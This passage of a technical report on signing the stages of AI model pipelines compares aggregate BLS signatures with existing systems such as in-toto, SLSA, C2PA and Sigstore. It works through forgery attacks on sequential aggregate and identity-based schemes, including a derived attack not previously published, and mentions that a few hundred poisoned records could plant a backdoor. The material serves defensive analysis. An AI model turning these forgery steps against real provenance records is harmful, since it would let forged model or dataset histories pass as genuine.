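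The paper doesn't say what somebody who kept *x*₁ and *x*₂ could do, but its equations give the answer. This is a derivation, not a published attack. Let the Curator sign *m* in first place, using its secrets *y*, *z*, *y*′ and *z*′. Its signature is (*A*, *B*, *C*) with

*B* = *A*^(*x*₁ + *my* + *y*′) and *C* = *A*^(*x*₂ + *mz* + *z*′).

The attacker then takes four steps:

1. It divides *B* by *A*^*x*₁ and *C* by *A*^*x*₂, which leaves *A*^(*my* + *y*′) and *A*^(*mz* + *z*′).
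2. It squares both and gets *A*^(2*my* + 2*y*′) and *A*^(2*mz* + 2*z*′). These are what the Curator would contribute when signing the message 2*m* in second place.
3. It multiplies *A*^*x*₁ and *A*^*x*₂ back in.
4. It adds its own contribution on 2*m* in first place, using a key that it registered honestly.

The result is a valid signature on 2*m* by the attacker and then the Curator, who signed neither that message nor in that place.

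Small numbers confirm this. In a group of 101 elements, let *d* = 3, *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 7, and let the secrets (*y*, *z*, *y*′, *z*′) be (2, 4, 6, 9) for the Curator and (1, 6, 2, 8) for the attacker. The Curator signs *m* = 10, so *B* = *A*^31 and *C* = *A*^56. Removing 5 and 7 leaves 26 and 49. Squaring doubles these to 52 and 98, and restoring 5 and 7 gives 57 and 105. The attacker's own contribution on the message 20 adds 22 and 128, for totals of 79 and 233. The verifier's left side has the exponent

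(7 − 3·5) + 20·(3 − 2) + (1·2 − 2·9) + 3·79 = 233,

which matches the exponent of *C*, so the forgery passes.

More generally, an attacker who has a signature on *m* in place *i* can forge one on *m* · *j*/*i* in any other place *j*. This method yields only one message per place, and the attacker can't choose it. If *m* comes from the digest of a document, the attacker needs another document whose digest gives *m* · *j*/*i*. Nobody knows a practical way to find one, so the forged signature is on a number that corresponds to no known document.

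Hashing gives no such protection in the 2020 scheme, because no place number there limits how far the attacker can scale the exponents.

Several organisations can run the setup together so that none of them learns *x*₁ or *x*₂. They first derive *Q* by hashing a public phrase into the group G₂, so that nobody knows *d*. Each organisation then picks two numbers *a* and *b* and publishes *g*₁^*a*, *g*₁^*b* and *P*^*b* / *Q*^*a*. Multiplying everybody's contributions gives *X*, *Y* and *U*. The secrets *x*₁ and *x*₂ are sums of the organisations' shares, and they stay unknown if at least one organisation erases its share. Each organisation must also prove that it knows its *a* and *b*. Otherwise the last organisation to contribute could cancel the others' contributions, as in a rogue-key attack.

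### Names instead of keys

Identity-based schemes avoid public-key registration by using each signer's name as its public key. A central issuer holds a master secret α and gives each signer a secret key computed from its name, for example *K* = *H*(name)^α. Users need only the issuer's public key and the list of names. A signer can't register a rogue key because the hash function determines everyone's public key.

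However, the issuer can compute every secret key and so can sign as anyone. A malicious issuer, or a thief who copied α, could forge the entire chain. Even if the issuer is honest, the evidence is weaker, because a Trainer facing a lawsuit could claim that the issuer signed in the Trainer's name.

Boldyreva and colleagues wanted such a scheme for routers, which would otherwise store the keys and certificates of thousands of networks. They suggested ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names and addresses, as the issuer at the top of a hierarchy. With ordinary BLS, a chain of five signers needs only five public keys, or 480 bytes. Saving 480 bytes is a poor reason to let one organisation sign for everybody. Revocation is also awkward, because a company can't easily change its name after its key is stolen. The issuer could add a date to each name, but every signer would then have to return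 regularly for a new key.

The 2007 paper's own identity-based scheme is a warning about new assumptions. A single signer's signature had three parts,

*X* = *u*^(*rh*) · *K*, *Y* = *v*^*r* · *K* and *Z* = *g*^*r*,

where *u*, *v* and *g* were public, *r* was random, and *h* was a hash of the signer's name and message. Boldyreva and colleagues based its security on a new problem, which they had argued was hard for any attacker that uses only the basic operations of the groups.

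Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009), in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, needed only two signatures by the same signer to forge a third on any message. Let the hash values be *h*₁ and *h*₂, and let *h*\* be the one for the new message. The attacker solves two linear equations,

β₁ + β₂ = 1 and β₁/*h*₁ + β₂/*h*₂ = 1/*h*\*.

It raises each *X*ᵢ to the power βᵢ/*h*ᵢ, multiplies the two results and raises the product to *h*\*. It computes the other parts as *Y*₁^β₁ · *Y*₂^β₂ and *Z*₁^β₁ · *Z*₂^β₂. The first equation keeps exactly one copy of *K* in *Y*, and the second does the same in *X*. The random numbers combine into *r*₁β₁ + *r*₂β₂, so the result has the form of a genuine signature.

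The same steps solve the supposedly hard problem in constant time. They use only basic group operations, which the earlier argument was meant to cover, so that argument must contain an error. Hwang and colleagues found no fault in the reduction from the scheme to the problem.

Boldyreva and colleagues withdrew the scheme and published a replacement with two master secrets. Its security again depends on a new, interactive assumption, which they don't claim is natural. They advise readers to regard the replacement as secure only against attackers limited to basic group operations.

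### Five keys, but how many signers?

The history guarantee requires at least one honest signer, so five keys give more protection when different people control them. If one company holds all five, an employee with access to its signing system can write the whole record alone. Keys held by separate companies may be little more independent if the same cloud provider stores them all. The registry should therefore record who owns and operates each key, and a policy can require that the Curator and the Trainer have no common owner.

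Some keys are also more useful to a thief than others. Someone who steals the Publisher's key can take the genuine chain up to the Tuner and add a false release statement with the true input digest, c6e2, and the output digest of malicious weights. Every signature and link would be valid, and only rerunning the format conversion would expose the swap. A thief who wanted to change the Curator's entry in a finished chain would need the Curator's key and the keys of everyone who signed later. A thief with only the Curator's key can just start a false chain and hope that an honest Trainer continues it.

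A hardware security module makes a key harder to copy because it signs on request without releasing the secret key. An intruder can then misuse the key only while they have access to the module. Most of these modules support RSA and the common elliptic curves, but few support the pairing curve BLS12-381. The US standard for digital signatures doesn't include any pairing-based scheme, so a company that must use approved algorithms can't rely on BLS alone. If the BLS key has to stay in ordinary server memory, five separate signatures from hardware-protected keys may be better evidence than one aggregate.

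BLS does have one key-management advantage because signing needs no random numbers. In the 2020 scheme, an attacker who learns the random *r* behind one signature can forge others. The attacker raises the new *B* to the power 1/*r* and divides by the previous *B*, which leaves *A*^(*my*). Raising this to the power *m*\*/*m* gives the signer's contribution for any other message *m*\*, and the same steps work on *C*.

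### Splitting and replacing keys

A company can divide a secret key among several devices so that no single theft is enough. For a two-out-of-three split of the BLS key *x*, it picks a random number *c* and gives device *i* the share *x*ᵢ = *x* + *ci*. Devices 1 and 2 sign with their shares, and anyone can combine the results:

(*H*(*m*)^*x*₁)^2 / *H*(*m*)^*x*₂ = *H*(*m*)^(2*x* + 2*c* − *x* − 2*c*) = *H*(*m*)^*x*.

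This is an ordinary BLS signature under the company's usual public key. Any other pair of devices also works, with different exponents. The company can replace *c* with a new number, which changes the shares but not the key, so a share stolen before the change can't be combined with one stolen after it. The signature doesn't reveal which two devices took part, so a company that wants to hold individual employees responsible needs separate keys or an internal log.

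Short-lived keys also limit the damage. The Trainer can create a key for a single run, register it, sign its stage statement and then erase the secret key. An attacker who breaks in later will find no key that can sign for that run. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, issues short-lived identity certificates on the same principle.

Every replacement key needs a new proof of knowledge, but the cryptocurrency Nimiq failed to enforce this. Its validators, the computers that approve new blocks, vote with BLS keys that the software combines. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-34068* explains that a validator could switch to a rogue voting key without supplying the proof, then make one signature look like the approval of a quorum. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34555 · Unknown · Nimiq-Transaction* (2026) dates the flaw's disclosure to 22 April and rates its severity as medium. Nimiq fixed the flaw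 in version 1.3.0.

### After a theft

Suppose the Curator signs a dataset in January, a thief copies its key in March, the Curator notices in April, and the Publisher completes the chain in June. The registry marks the key as withdrawn. A user who checks the release in July has to decide whether the Curator or the thief made the signature.

The aggregate doesn't show who used a key or when, because a key's BLS signature on a given statement is always the same group element. A trusted timestamp on the final aggregate shows that all five contributions existed by June, but not that the Curator's existed before March. If somebody had logged the two-party aggregate and its statements in January, the user could verify that entry and keep trusting the Curator's statement. A February log entry for the Trainer's aggregate would also be enough, because an honest Trainer had by then checked the Curator's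 statement and signed it as part of the history.

Without such an entry, users must doubt everything built on the dataset. If 50 models used it, all 50 chains are in question. The other four signatures are still good evidence of what those parties signed, since the security definition allows for an attacker who holds every key but one. But software that rejects any chain with a withdrawn key rejects all five statements. With five ordinary signatures, the user could ignore the Curator's and check the rest, but removing it from an aggregate requires a separate copy of that signature.

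Dates also stop a party from abusing revocation. A Trainer that regrets a statement could falsely claim that its key was stolen and disown everything it signed. If a log recorded the statement a year before the alleged theft, users can hold the Trainer to it. They should be more cautious about signatures from the weeks before the announcement, because owners rarely know exactly when a theft happened.

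### Finding the bad signature

Suppose an aggregate of five BLS signatures fails verification because their product is wrong by a factor δ. Any of the five could contain the δ, and the product would be the same in each case, so no amount of computing can identify the faulty one from the product alone. The check can also fail when every party signed correctly, if a comma in one statement has changed or a public key is outdated.

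If the parties kept the aggregate after each turn, an investigator can look for the first one that fails, which takes at most three checks for a chain of five. The first failure points to the party whose turn it was, or to damage in storage afterwards. Signers can protect themselves by verifying the aggregate before adding to it, because a Tuner that kept a valid four-party aggregate can show that the fault arose later. Keeping all the intermediate aggregates takes as much space as five separate BLS signatures, so aggregation no longer saves space.

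### A checklist of assumptions

| Assumption | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|
| Each public key belongs to the company the registry names | An impostor can sign as that company |
| Each signer proved that it knows its whole secret key (for the schemes of 2007, 2020 and 2025, and for BLS when all parties sign identical messages) | The owner of a rogue key can sign for other parties |
| Proofs of possession use their own hash function | An attacker can turn a victim's ordinary signature into a proof for a rogue key |
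| Nobody kept the setup secrets (2020 and 2025 schemes) | In the 2020 scheme, one first-place signature leads to forgeries on any message; in the 2025 scheme, the known attack gives one uncontrolled message per place |
| The central issuer is honest and its master secret is safe (identity-based schemes) | The issuer or a thief can sign as anyone |
| Different people control the five keys | One person can write or rewrite the whole record |
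| Random numbers used in signing stay secret (not needed for BLS) | An attacker can reorder signers in the 2007 scheme or forge statements in the 2020 scheme |
| No thief has a signer's secret key | The thief can make false statements in that party's name, and with the Publisher's key can attach a true history to malicious weights |
| A trusted log recorded the aggregate after each turn | After a theft, users can't tell old signatures from the thief's |
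| Users learn promptly about withdrawn keys | They accept new signatures made by the thief |
| The verification software makes every required check | Forged signatures can pass even if all the keys are safe |
| The parties kept the intermediate aggregates | Nobody can find out which contribution made a check fail |

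## What do existing signing systems for models use, and would aggregation improve them?

Most systems for signing models are adapted from systems for signing software. The ones described here use ordinary signatures and record order with digests. A statement lists the digests of the files or statements that came before it, and a verifier follows these back to the beginning.

### Order from digests

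In the in-toto framework of Torres-Arias and colleagues, a project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each step, and rules about the input and output files. Whoever performs a step signs a link, which records the command they ran and the digests of the files before and after it. For the five-party pipeline, the layout could require the Trainer's input to match the Curator's output, and the verifier would then check that the digest a95d appears in both links. If the Curator's link is missing, the check fails because the layout requires one.

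The links don't contain each other's digests, though. Two steps are ordered only if a layout rule connects the output of one to the input of the other. If the owner forgets the rule about the curated dataset, the check still passes but provides no evidence that the Trainer used that dataset.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how a particular file was produced. Its provenance statement, which uses in-toto's format, names the platform that built the file, the instructions it followed and the digests of the inputs. At the lowest of the three build levels, the statement only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build platform signs it. At the third, the platform must also keep its signing key out of reach of the jobs it runs. If a training platform met the third level, an engineer could not use the training script to edit the record of a run. To establish the order of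 several runs, a verifier again has to match inputs to earlier outputs.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group whose standard attaches signed histories, called Content Credentials, to photographs and videos. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to datasets and models. A credential lists an asset's ingredients, with a digest of each. A tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the tuning dataset. A checkpoint can list the previous checkpoint and the training data, so people can trace several releases back to a shared checkpoint. An asset can have any number of ingredients, so the format also suits merged and branching pipelines. Atlas, the enclave prototype, builds on the same standard.

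The guidance is weaker on large datasets. C2PA notes that a language model's training set can contain trillions of items, but its method for collections is a plain list of addresses and digests. For a trillion items, the 32-byte digests alone would take up 32 terabytes, whereas a hash tree can represent the whole collection with a single root. The example dataset has three parts with one file in each. Another example names SHA-1 as the hash function for a model parameter file, although researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 digest in 2017.

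The most complete proposed chain of signed records is in an internet draft from March 2026, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026). It proposes separate signed records for the training data, the weights, each quantised version, each deployment and every model output. Each record includes the digest of the previous one. The record of a quantised model also lists how far each layer's weights moved during conversion, because an unusually large error in one layer may mean that someone tampered with it.

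This is much like the chain of five stage statements, except that one company issues all the records. Sharif acknowledges that a thief who gets the company's root key can forge the entire chain. The company could also rewrite the chain itself. Revocation is crude because users must reject everything signed with a withdrawn key, including outputs from before the theft.

The draft has little official standing. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and this one expired on 2 October 2026 unless a new version replaced it.

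### Signing a model with Sigstore

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is the Open Source Security Foundation's signing format specifically for models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes its layers. The signer's software creates a manifest, written as an in-toto statement, that lists every file in the model with its digest. An envelope holds the manifest and the signature. An outer wrapper, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed model made verification fail.

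One signature on the manifest is safer than a signature on every file. With separate signatures, someone could combine the weights from one version with the settings from another, and each file would still pass verification. The manifest also lets users check only the files they load. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry-run Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), notes that a hub may offer the same model in several file formats when a user needs only one. Very large files can have a separate digest for each portion.

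Signers can use a key they already have or a certificate from their company. They can also use Sigstore, which spares them from looking after a key. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. The publisher's software generates a new key pair.
2. The publisher logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the new public key to that account. It is typically valid for only ten minutes.
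4. The publisher signs the manifest and submits the signature, the certificate and the digest to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
5. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log, and the publisher can discard the secret key.

Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented the format that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. NVIDIA is the clearest adopter, and says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

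Google has also tried signing on Kaggle, its hub for models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs a model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to do anything, which may be the only way to get most of their models signed. But someone who stole an upload token would presumably get a valid signature too. The real publisher could discover this only by watching the log for uploads it didn't make.

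All this covers little more than the Publisher's end of the pipeline. CoSAI defines three levels of maturity. At level 1, a developer signs the model as a single sealed object. Level 2 adds chaining, in which signatures link a model to the models and data it came from. At level 3, signed statements also describe how the developer made and tested the model, and software checks them against a policy. An OMS signature on a release is level 1. The five stage statements with linked digests would reach level 2, and level 3 if users had a policy to check them against. None of the three levels requires aggregation. CoSAI also warns that companies will have to work with suppliers at different levels, so a level 3 user must decide what to do with a base model that has only a plain signature.

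Government guidance also supports signing but doesn't choose a system. The NSA guidance recommends that organisations sign a dataset when they take it in and have trusted certificate authorities vouch for the signers. It also recommends quantum-resistant signatures, which excludes both BLS and the elliptic-curve signatures that Sigstore uses by default. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's joint guidance (2025), updated in March 2026, still describes tracking every change to a dataset as a method in development.

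### What a public log adds

A transparency log is a hash tree that only grows. Suppose it has four entries and the root *r*₄, and an outsider saves a copy of that root. After two more entries, the root is

*r*₆ = *H*( *r*₄ ‖ *H*(ℓ₅ ‖ ℓ₆) ).

To prove that the first four entries are unchanged, the operator sends the outsider *H*(ℓ₅ ‖ ℓ₆). The outsider combines it with the saved root and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator had altered the second entry, the new root would be computed from a different value in place of *r*₄, and the check would pass only if two different inputs had the same SHA-256 digest. Nobody knows how to find such inputs.

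The saved root also dates the entries. If the outsider saved it on 3 March, all four entries existed by then, whatever dates they contain. Sigstore depends on this kind of evidence because its signing certificates expire after ten minutes. Someone who verifies a model a year after its release needs to know that the publisher signed it within those ten minutes, and the log entry's timestamp shows this.

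A log also exposes a rewrite that all five parties agree on, which an aggregate signature alone can't do. Suppose they finish a chain in January and, after a copyright claim in June, sign a new one that omits the disputed source. Nobody can tell from the new aggregate that an earlier one existed. With a log, the January entry is still there and the replacement has a June date. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention that a log also lets users be sure they are getting the same version of a model as everybody else and not one made to target them.

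A log doesn't stop the Trainer from logging two different statements in January and later showing whichever suits it better. Entries usually contain only digests, so outsiders couldn't read the two statements, but if the entries named the training run, outsiders could see that there were two and ask why. A dishonest log operator might also show different versions of the log to different people. Users can detect this by comparing roots, or rely on independent witnesses who check and sign each new root.

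Transparency logs work equally well with ordinary and aggregate signatures, but aggregation would save little space in Sigstore. Each Sigstore signature comes with its own certificate, usually several hundred bytes long, and a proof from the log. In a log of a billion entries, that proof contains 30 digests, or 960 bytes. Aggregation would remove the 64-byte signature but not the certificate or the proof.

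### Hashing takes most of the time

Before anyone can sign or verify a model, they have to hash it. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed their signing software on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Hashing and signing the 263 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-70B files took 168.3 seconds, of which hashing took 167.4. In verification, the steps other than hashing took about 6 milliseconds.

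Smaller models took far less time per gigabyte. Hashing the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B took only 1.05 seconds, and most of the remaining 0.43 seconds was spent contacting the log. The smaller model fit in the machine's memory, but the larger one didn't, so disk speed limited how fast it could be hashed.

Gan and Ghodsi built their system, Sentry, to speed up hashing. Their largest test model, GPT2-XL, took up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU, compared with 34 seconds to save. At that speed, checking a model every time it is loaded would be a nuisance. It would also force the data through the CPU's main memory, even though newer systems can load weights from storage directly into a GPU.

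Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. It divides them into blocks of 8,192 bytes and gives each block to a separate thread. The threads then combine the digests in pairs, as in any hash tree, until one remains. A complication is that the layers of a model end up scattered around the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways to deal with this:

- Copying all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory before hashing is simple, but it doubles the memory needed. For GPT2-XL that meant another 8.6 gigabytes.
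- Hashing each layer separately gives every layer its own digest, so a verifier can see which layers a Tuner changed. This was usually the slowest method, especially for models with many layers.
- Hashing the layers where they are, with a table that tells each thread where to read, was fastest in most tests and needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL.

The in-place method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the processor. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the hash function SHA-3. If the 26 seconds were also for SHA-3, the time fell to about a tenth of a second. Gains with SHA-256 were smaller, at most about 30-fold on the same GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Signing the result took about 9 milliseconds.

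The 269-fold figure overstates the GPU's advantage, because the processor in that comparison hashed the file sequentially. Meiklejohn and colleagues' software split its files into pieces and hashed them in parallel, at about 28 gigabytes per second when the model fit in memory. Sentry's best result works out to nearly 90 gigabytes per second. The hardware and hash functions differ, but this suggests that Sentry is roughly three times as fast as a large server that also works in parallel.

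Datasets need another method because training programs shuffle them, and a hash tree depends on the order of its leaves. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the digests of the samples. The total is the same in any order, so the program can keep a running sum for each data provider and compare it with the provider's signed value at the end. In tests with 50,000 small images and 40,000 text samples, authentication ran up to 180 times as fast as on the processor. The whole process of loading and preparing the data ran up to 27 times as fast for images and 10 times as fast for text.

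This method makes ordinary signatures from many providers quick to check. Going from one provider to 128 increased the authentication time by only 15%, and the GPU checked all 128 signatures in 128 milliseconds. Checking a BLS aggregate of 128 signatures would need 129 pairings. At the speed reported in the study of vehicle networks, about 1.1 milliseconds per pairing, this would take about 142 milliseconds on a single processor core.

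However, the lattice hash looks too short to be safe. Each digest in Sentry is a row of 32 numbers, and each number wraps around at 65,536. An attacker who controls many samples can search for replacements whose digests add up to the original total. If the attacker can freely replace 32,768 of the 50,000 images, the generalised birthday attack would need something like 2^47 steps, which is feasible today. This is an estimate, not a published attack on Sentry. The standard version uses 1,024 numbers, or 2,048 bytes, per digest, which makes such attacks infeasible. A longer digest would presumably slow Sentry down somewhat. The hash trees Sentry uses for models don't have this problem.

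### The arithmetic at three scales

The table compares ordinary elliptic-curve signatures with the BLS aggregate of 2003, assuming every signer has a different key and signs a different message. An ordinary signature takes 64 bytes and its public key takes 33. The aggregate takes 48 bytes and each BLS key takes 96. The times are for one processor core, at 1.1 milliseconds per pairing and roughly 0.1 milliseconds per ordinary signature.

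| | 5 stages | 10,000 contributors | 1 billion records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signatures | 320 bytes | 640 kilobytes | 64 gigabytes |
| BLS aggregate | 48 bytes | 48 bytes | 48 bytes |
| Ordinary signatures with their keys | 485 bytes | 970 kilobytes | 97 gigabytes |
| BLS aggregate with its keys | 528 bytes | 960 kilobytes | 96 gigabytes |
| Time to check ordinary signatures | 0.5 milliseconds | 1 second | 28 hours |
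| Time to check the aggregate | 6.6 milliseconds | 11 seconds | 13 days |

If the verifier also has to download the keys, the saving almost disappears, and for five signers the aggregate and its keys take more space than ordinary signatures and theirs. BLS also works with the two groups swapped, which makes each key 48 bytes and the signature 96. In the larger cases, the total is then about half that of ordinary signatures and their keys. The verifier also needs the messages in every case.

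A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 140 gigabytes of weights. Aggregating the signatures from five stages saves 272 bytes, or 176 bytes with the 144-byte signatures of the 2020 and 2025 schemes. On a connection of one gigabit per second, the weights take about 19 minutes to download and 272 bytes take 2 microseconds. At the speeds Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, hashing the weights would take about 5 seconds from memory or 90 seconds from disk. No user would notice whether the signature check then took 0.5 milliseconds or 7 milliseconds.

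Suppose ten thousand people each donate recordings to a dataset and sign them. Anyone can multiply their BLS signatures together, so the contributors don't have to wait for each other. A sequential scheme such as the one from 2020 needs only three pairings, but the contributors would have to sign one after another. If each took an hour to respond, signing would take about 14 months.

Aggregation becomes much more attractive if everyone signs the same message. The Collector could first put all 10,000 contributions into a hash tree, then send each contributor the root and a 448-byte proof (14 digests) that their recordings are included. Contributors who agree with the result would then sign the root. The verifier multiplies the public keys together and computes two pairings, which takes about 2 milliseconds. If it already has the keys from a registry, it needs only the 48-byte signature and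 a 1,250-byte list of who signed (one bit per person), whereas ordinary signatures would take 640,000 bytes.

This requires proofs of possession for all the keys, because the messages are identical. The contributors must also return to sign after the collection closes, and some won't. But those who do sign have approved the final dataset, whereas separate signatures show only that they contributed something at some point.

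For a billion records, aggregation reduces 64 gigabytes of signatures to 48 bytes. Checking the aggregate takes about a billion pairings, or 13 days on one core. A verifier can divide this work among many processors, but the work of checking ordinary signatures is just as easy to divide. Good software also shares the last part of the calculation among all the pairings, which could cut the time several-fold.

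The number of pairings also falls if the same people signed many records, because

*e*(*H*(*m*₁), *pk*) · *e*(*H*(*m*₂), *pk*) = *e*(*H*(*m*₁) · *H*(*m*₂), *pk*).

For a billion records from 10,000 contributors, the verifier needs only 10,001 pairings, which take 11 seconds. It must also hash every record to an element of the curve group, which is slower than ordinary hashing. At a tenth of a millisecond per record, a plausible speed for current software, this hashing takes another 28 hours.

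The same reasoning applies to Sharif's proposal to sign every output of a model. A provider that signs a billion outputs with one key could aggregate the signatures and let auditors check them with two pairings. But it could also collect each hour's outputs in a hash tree and sign the root, which would take far less computation than producing a billion signatures. Users would then wait up to an hour for an answer's proof.

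### A signed hash tree instead

For a large dataset, a hash tree with one signed root provides most of what people might want from an aggregate signature. The root and an ordinary signature take 96 bytes for any number of records. To check one record out of a billion, a user needs that record and 30 digests, whereas checking an aggregate would require all billion messages.

Meiklejohn and colleagues measured a more elaborate tree that hides its contents. It places each record at a position computed with a secret key and stores a digest of the record mixed with a random value. The developer can prove that a particular article is or isn't in the training data without revealing other records. Building the tree for 100 million records took 96 seconds, and creating or checking a proof took tens of microseconds. If building time scales linearly, a billion records would take about 16 minutes, but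 they wouldn't fit in the test machine's memory.

An aggregate signature can't show that an article is missing unless the developer discloses all the signed messages for a user to check. Like any signed digest, though, the tree doesn't prove that the developer trained on the data in it.

Only the Collector signs the root, so it doesn't include the contributors' approval. To add that approval, the Collector can store each contributor's ordinary signature next to the record before building the tree. Users can then check the signatures on a random sample. If 1% of the signatures are invalid, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But 250 false records might be enough for a backdoor, and a sample of that size would almost certainly miss them among a billion. Finding them requires checking every signature, which an auditor could do once, using 28 hours of processor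 time, and then publish a signed result.

### Where aggregation would be worth the trouble

Aggregation helps most when many independent parties sign the same message and many verifiers already have their keys. For example, if 20 witnesses of a transparency log sign a new root every few minutes, their ordinary signatures total 1,280 bytes each time, and everyone who uses the log has to fetch and check them. An aggregate BLS signature from all 20 is 48 bytes long and takes two pairings to verify. Aggregation could also help devices that receive updated models over a slow radio link, as long as the update is small.

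Blockchains are the other common suggestion, since thousands of computers store and repeat every check. Whether aggregation saves money there depends on the messages being signed. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Checking an ordinary signature costs 3,000 gas, and transmitting it costs about 1,000 more. On the BLS12-381 curve, which Ethereum has supported since 2025, a check costs 37,700 gas plus 32,600 per pairing. If five parties sign five different stage statements, the check needs six pairings and costs 233,300 gas, while five ordinary signatures would cost about 20,000.

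If all the parties sign one message and the contract already holds their combined key, verification takes two pairings and uses 102,900 units of gas for any number of signers. The aggregate then uses less gas than separate signatures once there are somewhere between 25 and 30 signers. A training pipeline with five parties has too few signers to save gas this way, even if they all sign a single release manifest.

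Aggregation also makes the records harder to maintain. Suppose one of the 10,000 contributors withdraws consent and the Collector deletes their recordings. The Collector can remove that person's signature from an aggregate only if it kept a separate copy, and keeping copies for everyone cancels the storage savings. A hash tree also needs a new root after a deletion, but the Collector can compute it from the remaining data and sign it.

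Aggregation would also require a new format, which somebody would have to define and get hubs and verification tools to support. The envelope that OMS uses can hold several signatures, but only for a single statement, and an aggregate over five stage statements would belong to five envelopes at once. CoSAI already considers the variety of signing formats a problem for companies that exchange models. Ordinary signatures on linked statements would work with the software that NVIDIA and others use now, and a pipeline could adopt them one stage at a time.

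## How long will pairing-based signatures stay trustworthy?

Most signatures on the internet only have to work briefly. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's signature must resist forgery during the connection, and a forgery method discovered ten years later does no harm. A provenance record must resist forgery for as long as anyone might question the dataset or model it describes. Copyright claims, safety investigations and discoveries of poisoning can all come years after a release, and old base models remain in use through the models fine-tuned from them.

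Campbell (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Security*, therefore argues that a signature on an AI artefact must stay secure for as long as the artefact is in use, not just when it is signed. A US executive order, however, sets an earlier deadline for encryption than for signatures. Important federal systems have until the end of 2030 to replace the way they agree on encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to replace their signatures (Ars Technica, *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, 2026). According to the order, encryption comes first because adversaries can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later (White House, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*).

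### A forged past

Suppose that in 2036 someone can compute secret keys from public keys. They could compute the secret keys for the five public keys in a 2026 release, then write five new stage statements dated 2026 and sign them. Each key has only one valid BLS signature on a given statement, so each forged signature would be identical to the one the real party would have made, and examining the aggregate could not reveal the forgery.

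Genuine records suffer too, because the Trainer can then disown a true statement without even having to claim that its key was stolen.

Campbell calls this threat "harvest-now, forge-later". The comparison with encryption is a little misleading, because the forger needs to harvest only public keys. A more hopeful difference is that the keeper of a signed record can add new protection to it at any time before the break, whereas nobody can re-encrypt a message that an adversary has already copied.

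Old signatures can also weaken gradually. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents working with cryptographers reduced the resources needed to forge signatures under 1024-bit RSA keys, which developers once used routinely. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

Digests last longer than the signatures on them. Known quantum algorithms speed up attacks on hash functions much less than attacks on elliptic curves, and SHA-256 should still resist quantum attacks. If a user in 2036 has a trustworthy copy of the last statement's digest, they can still use the linked digests to detect changes to the four earlier statements, even though all five signatures can no longer be trusted.

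### Attacks on the discrete logarithm

All the pairing-based schemes in the earlier comparisons fail if discrete logarithms become easy, whether their proofs assume CDH, co-CDH, SXDH or something stronger. An attacker who can recover the secret key *x* from *g*^*x* can forge the signer's signature on any message.

The best published general attack on a group of prime order *p* takes about √*p* steps on an ordinary computer. For BLS12-381, whose groups have a 255-bit order, that is roughly 2^127 steps. An attacker can reuse much of the work from one key to the next, so finding five keys takes only two or three times as much work as finding one.

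Pairings also give attackers a second route. From the public key *g*₂^*x*, anyone can compute

*e*(*g*₁, *g*₂^*x*) = *e*(*g*₁, *g*₂)^*x*,

which moves the problem from an elliptic curve into G₃. That group lies inside a large finite field, where attackers can use a faster method, the number field sieve. In 2016, Kim and Barbulescu published an improved sieve that lowered the estimated security of BN254, then a popular pairing curve, from 128 bits to around 100. (An attack on a system with *b* bits of security takes about 2^*b* operations.) Developers moved to larger curves such as BLS12-381 partly for this reason. Pairing-based signatures have thus already lost security once to a new algorithm on ordinary computers.

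A large quantum computer would do far more damage. Given *g* and *h* = *g*^*x*, Shor's algorithm uses the function

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*^*a* · *h*^*b* = *g*^(*a* + *xb*).

Adding *x* to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b* leaves the result unchanged, so the function repeats at a step that contains the secret *x*. In the toy group of 11 elements, where the Curator's key is 3, *f*(0, 1) and *f*(3, 0) are both *g*^3. In a real group, an ordinary computer would need far too many trials to find a repetition. A quantum computer evaluates the function on a combination of all inputs at once and uses interference between them to measure the step. The work grows only as a modest power of the key length, so longer keys don't help much.

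Roetteler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that attacking a curve over a 256-bit field with Shor's algorithm would take 2,330 error-corrected qubits. Their formula gives about 3,460 for a 381-bit field like that of BLS12-381, though later researchers have found ways to use fewer. Spiegel (2026), in *RSA が破られたとか誰が言い出したのやら*, notes that no practical machine of this kind exists yet. Shor's algorithm also breaks RSA and ordinary elliptic-curve signatures, so replacing BLS with either of them would not help in the long run.

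### The warnings of December 2026

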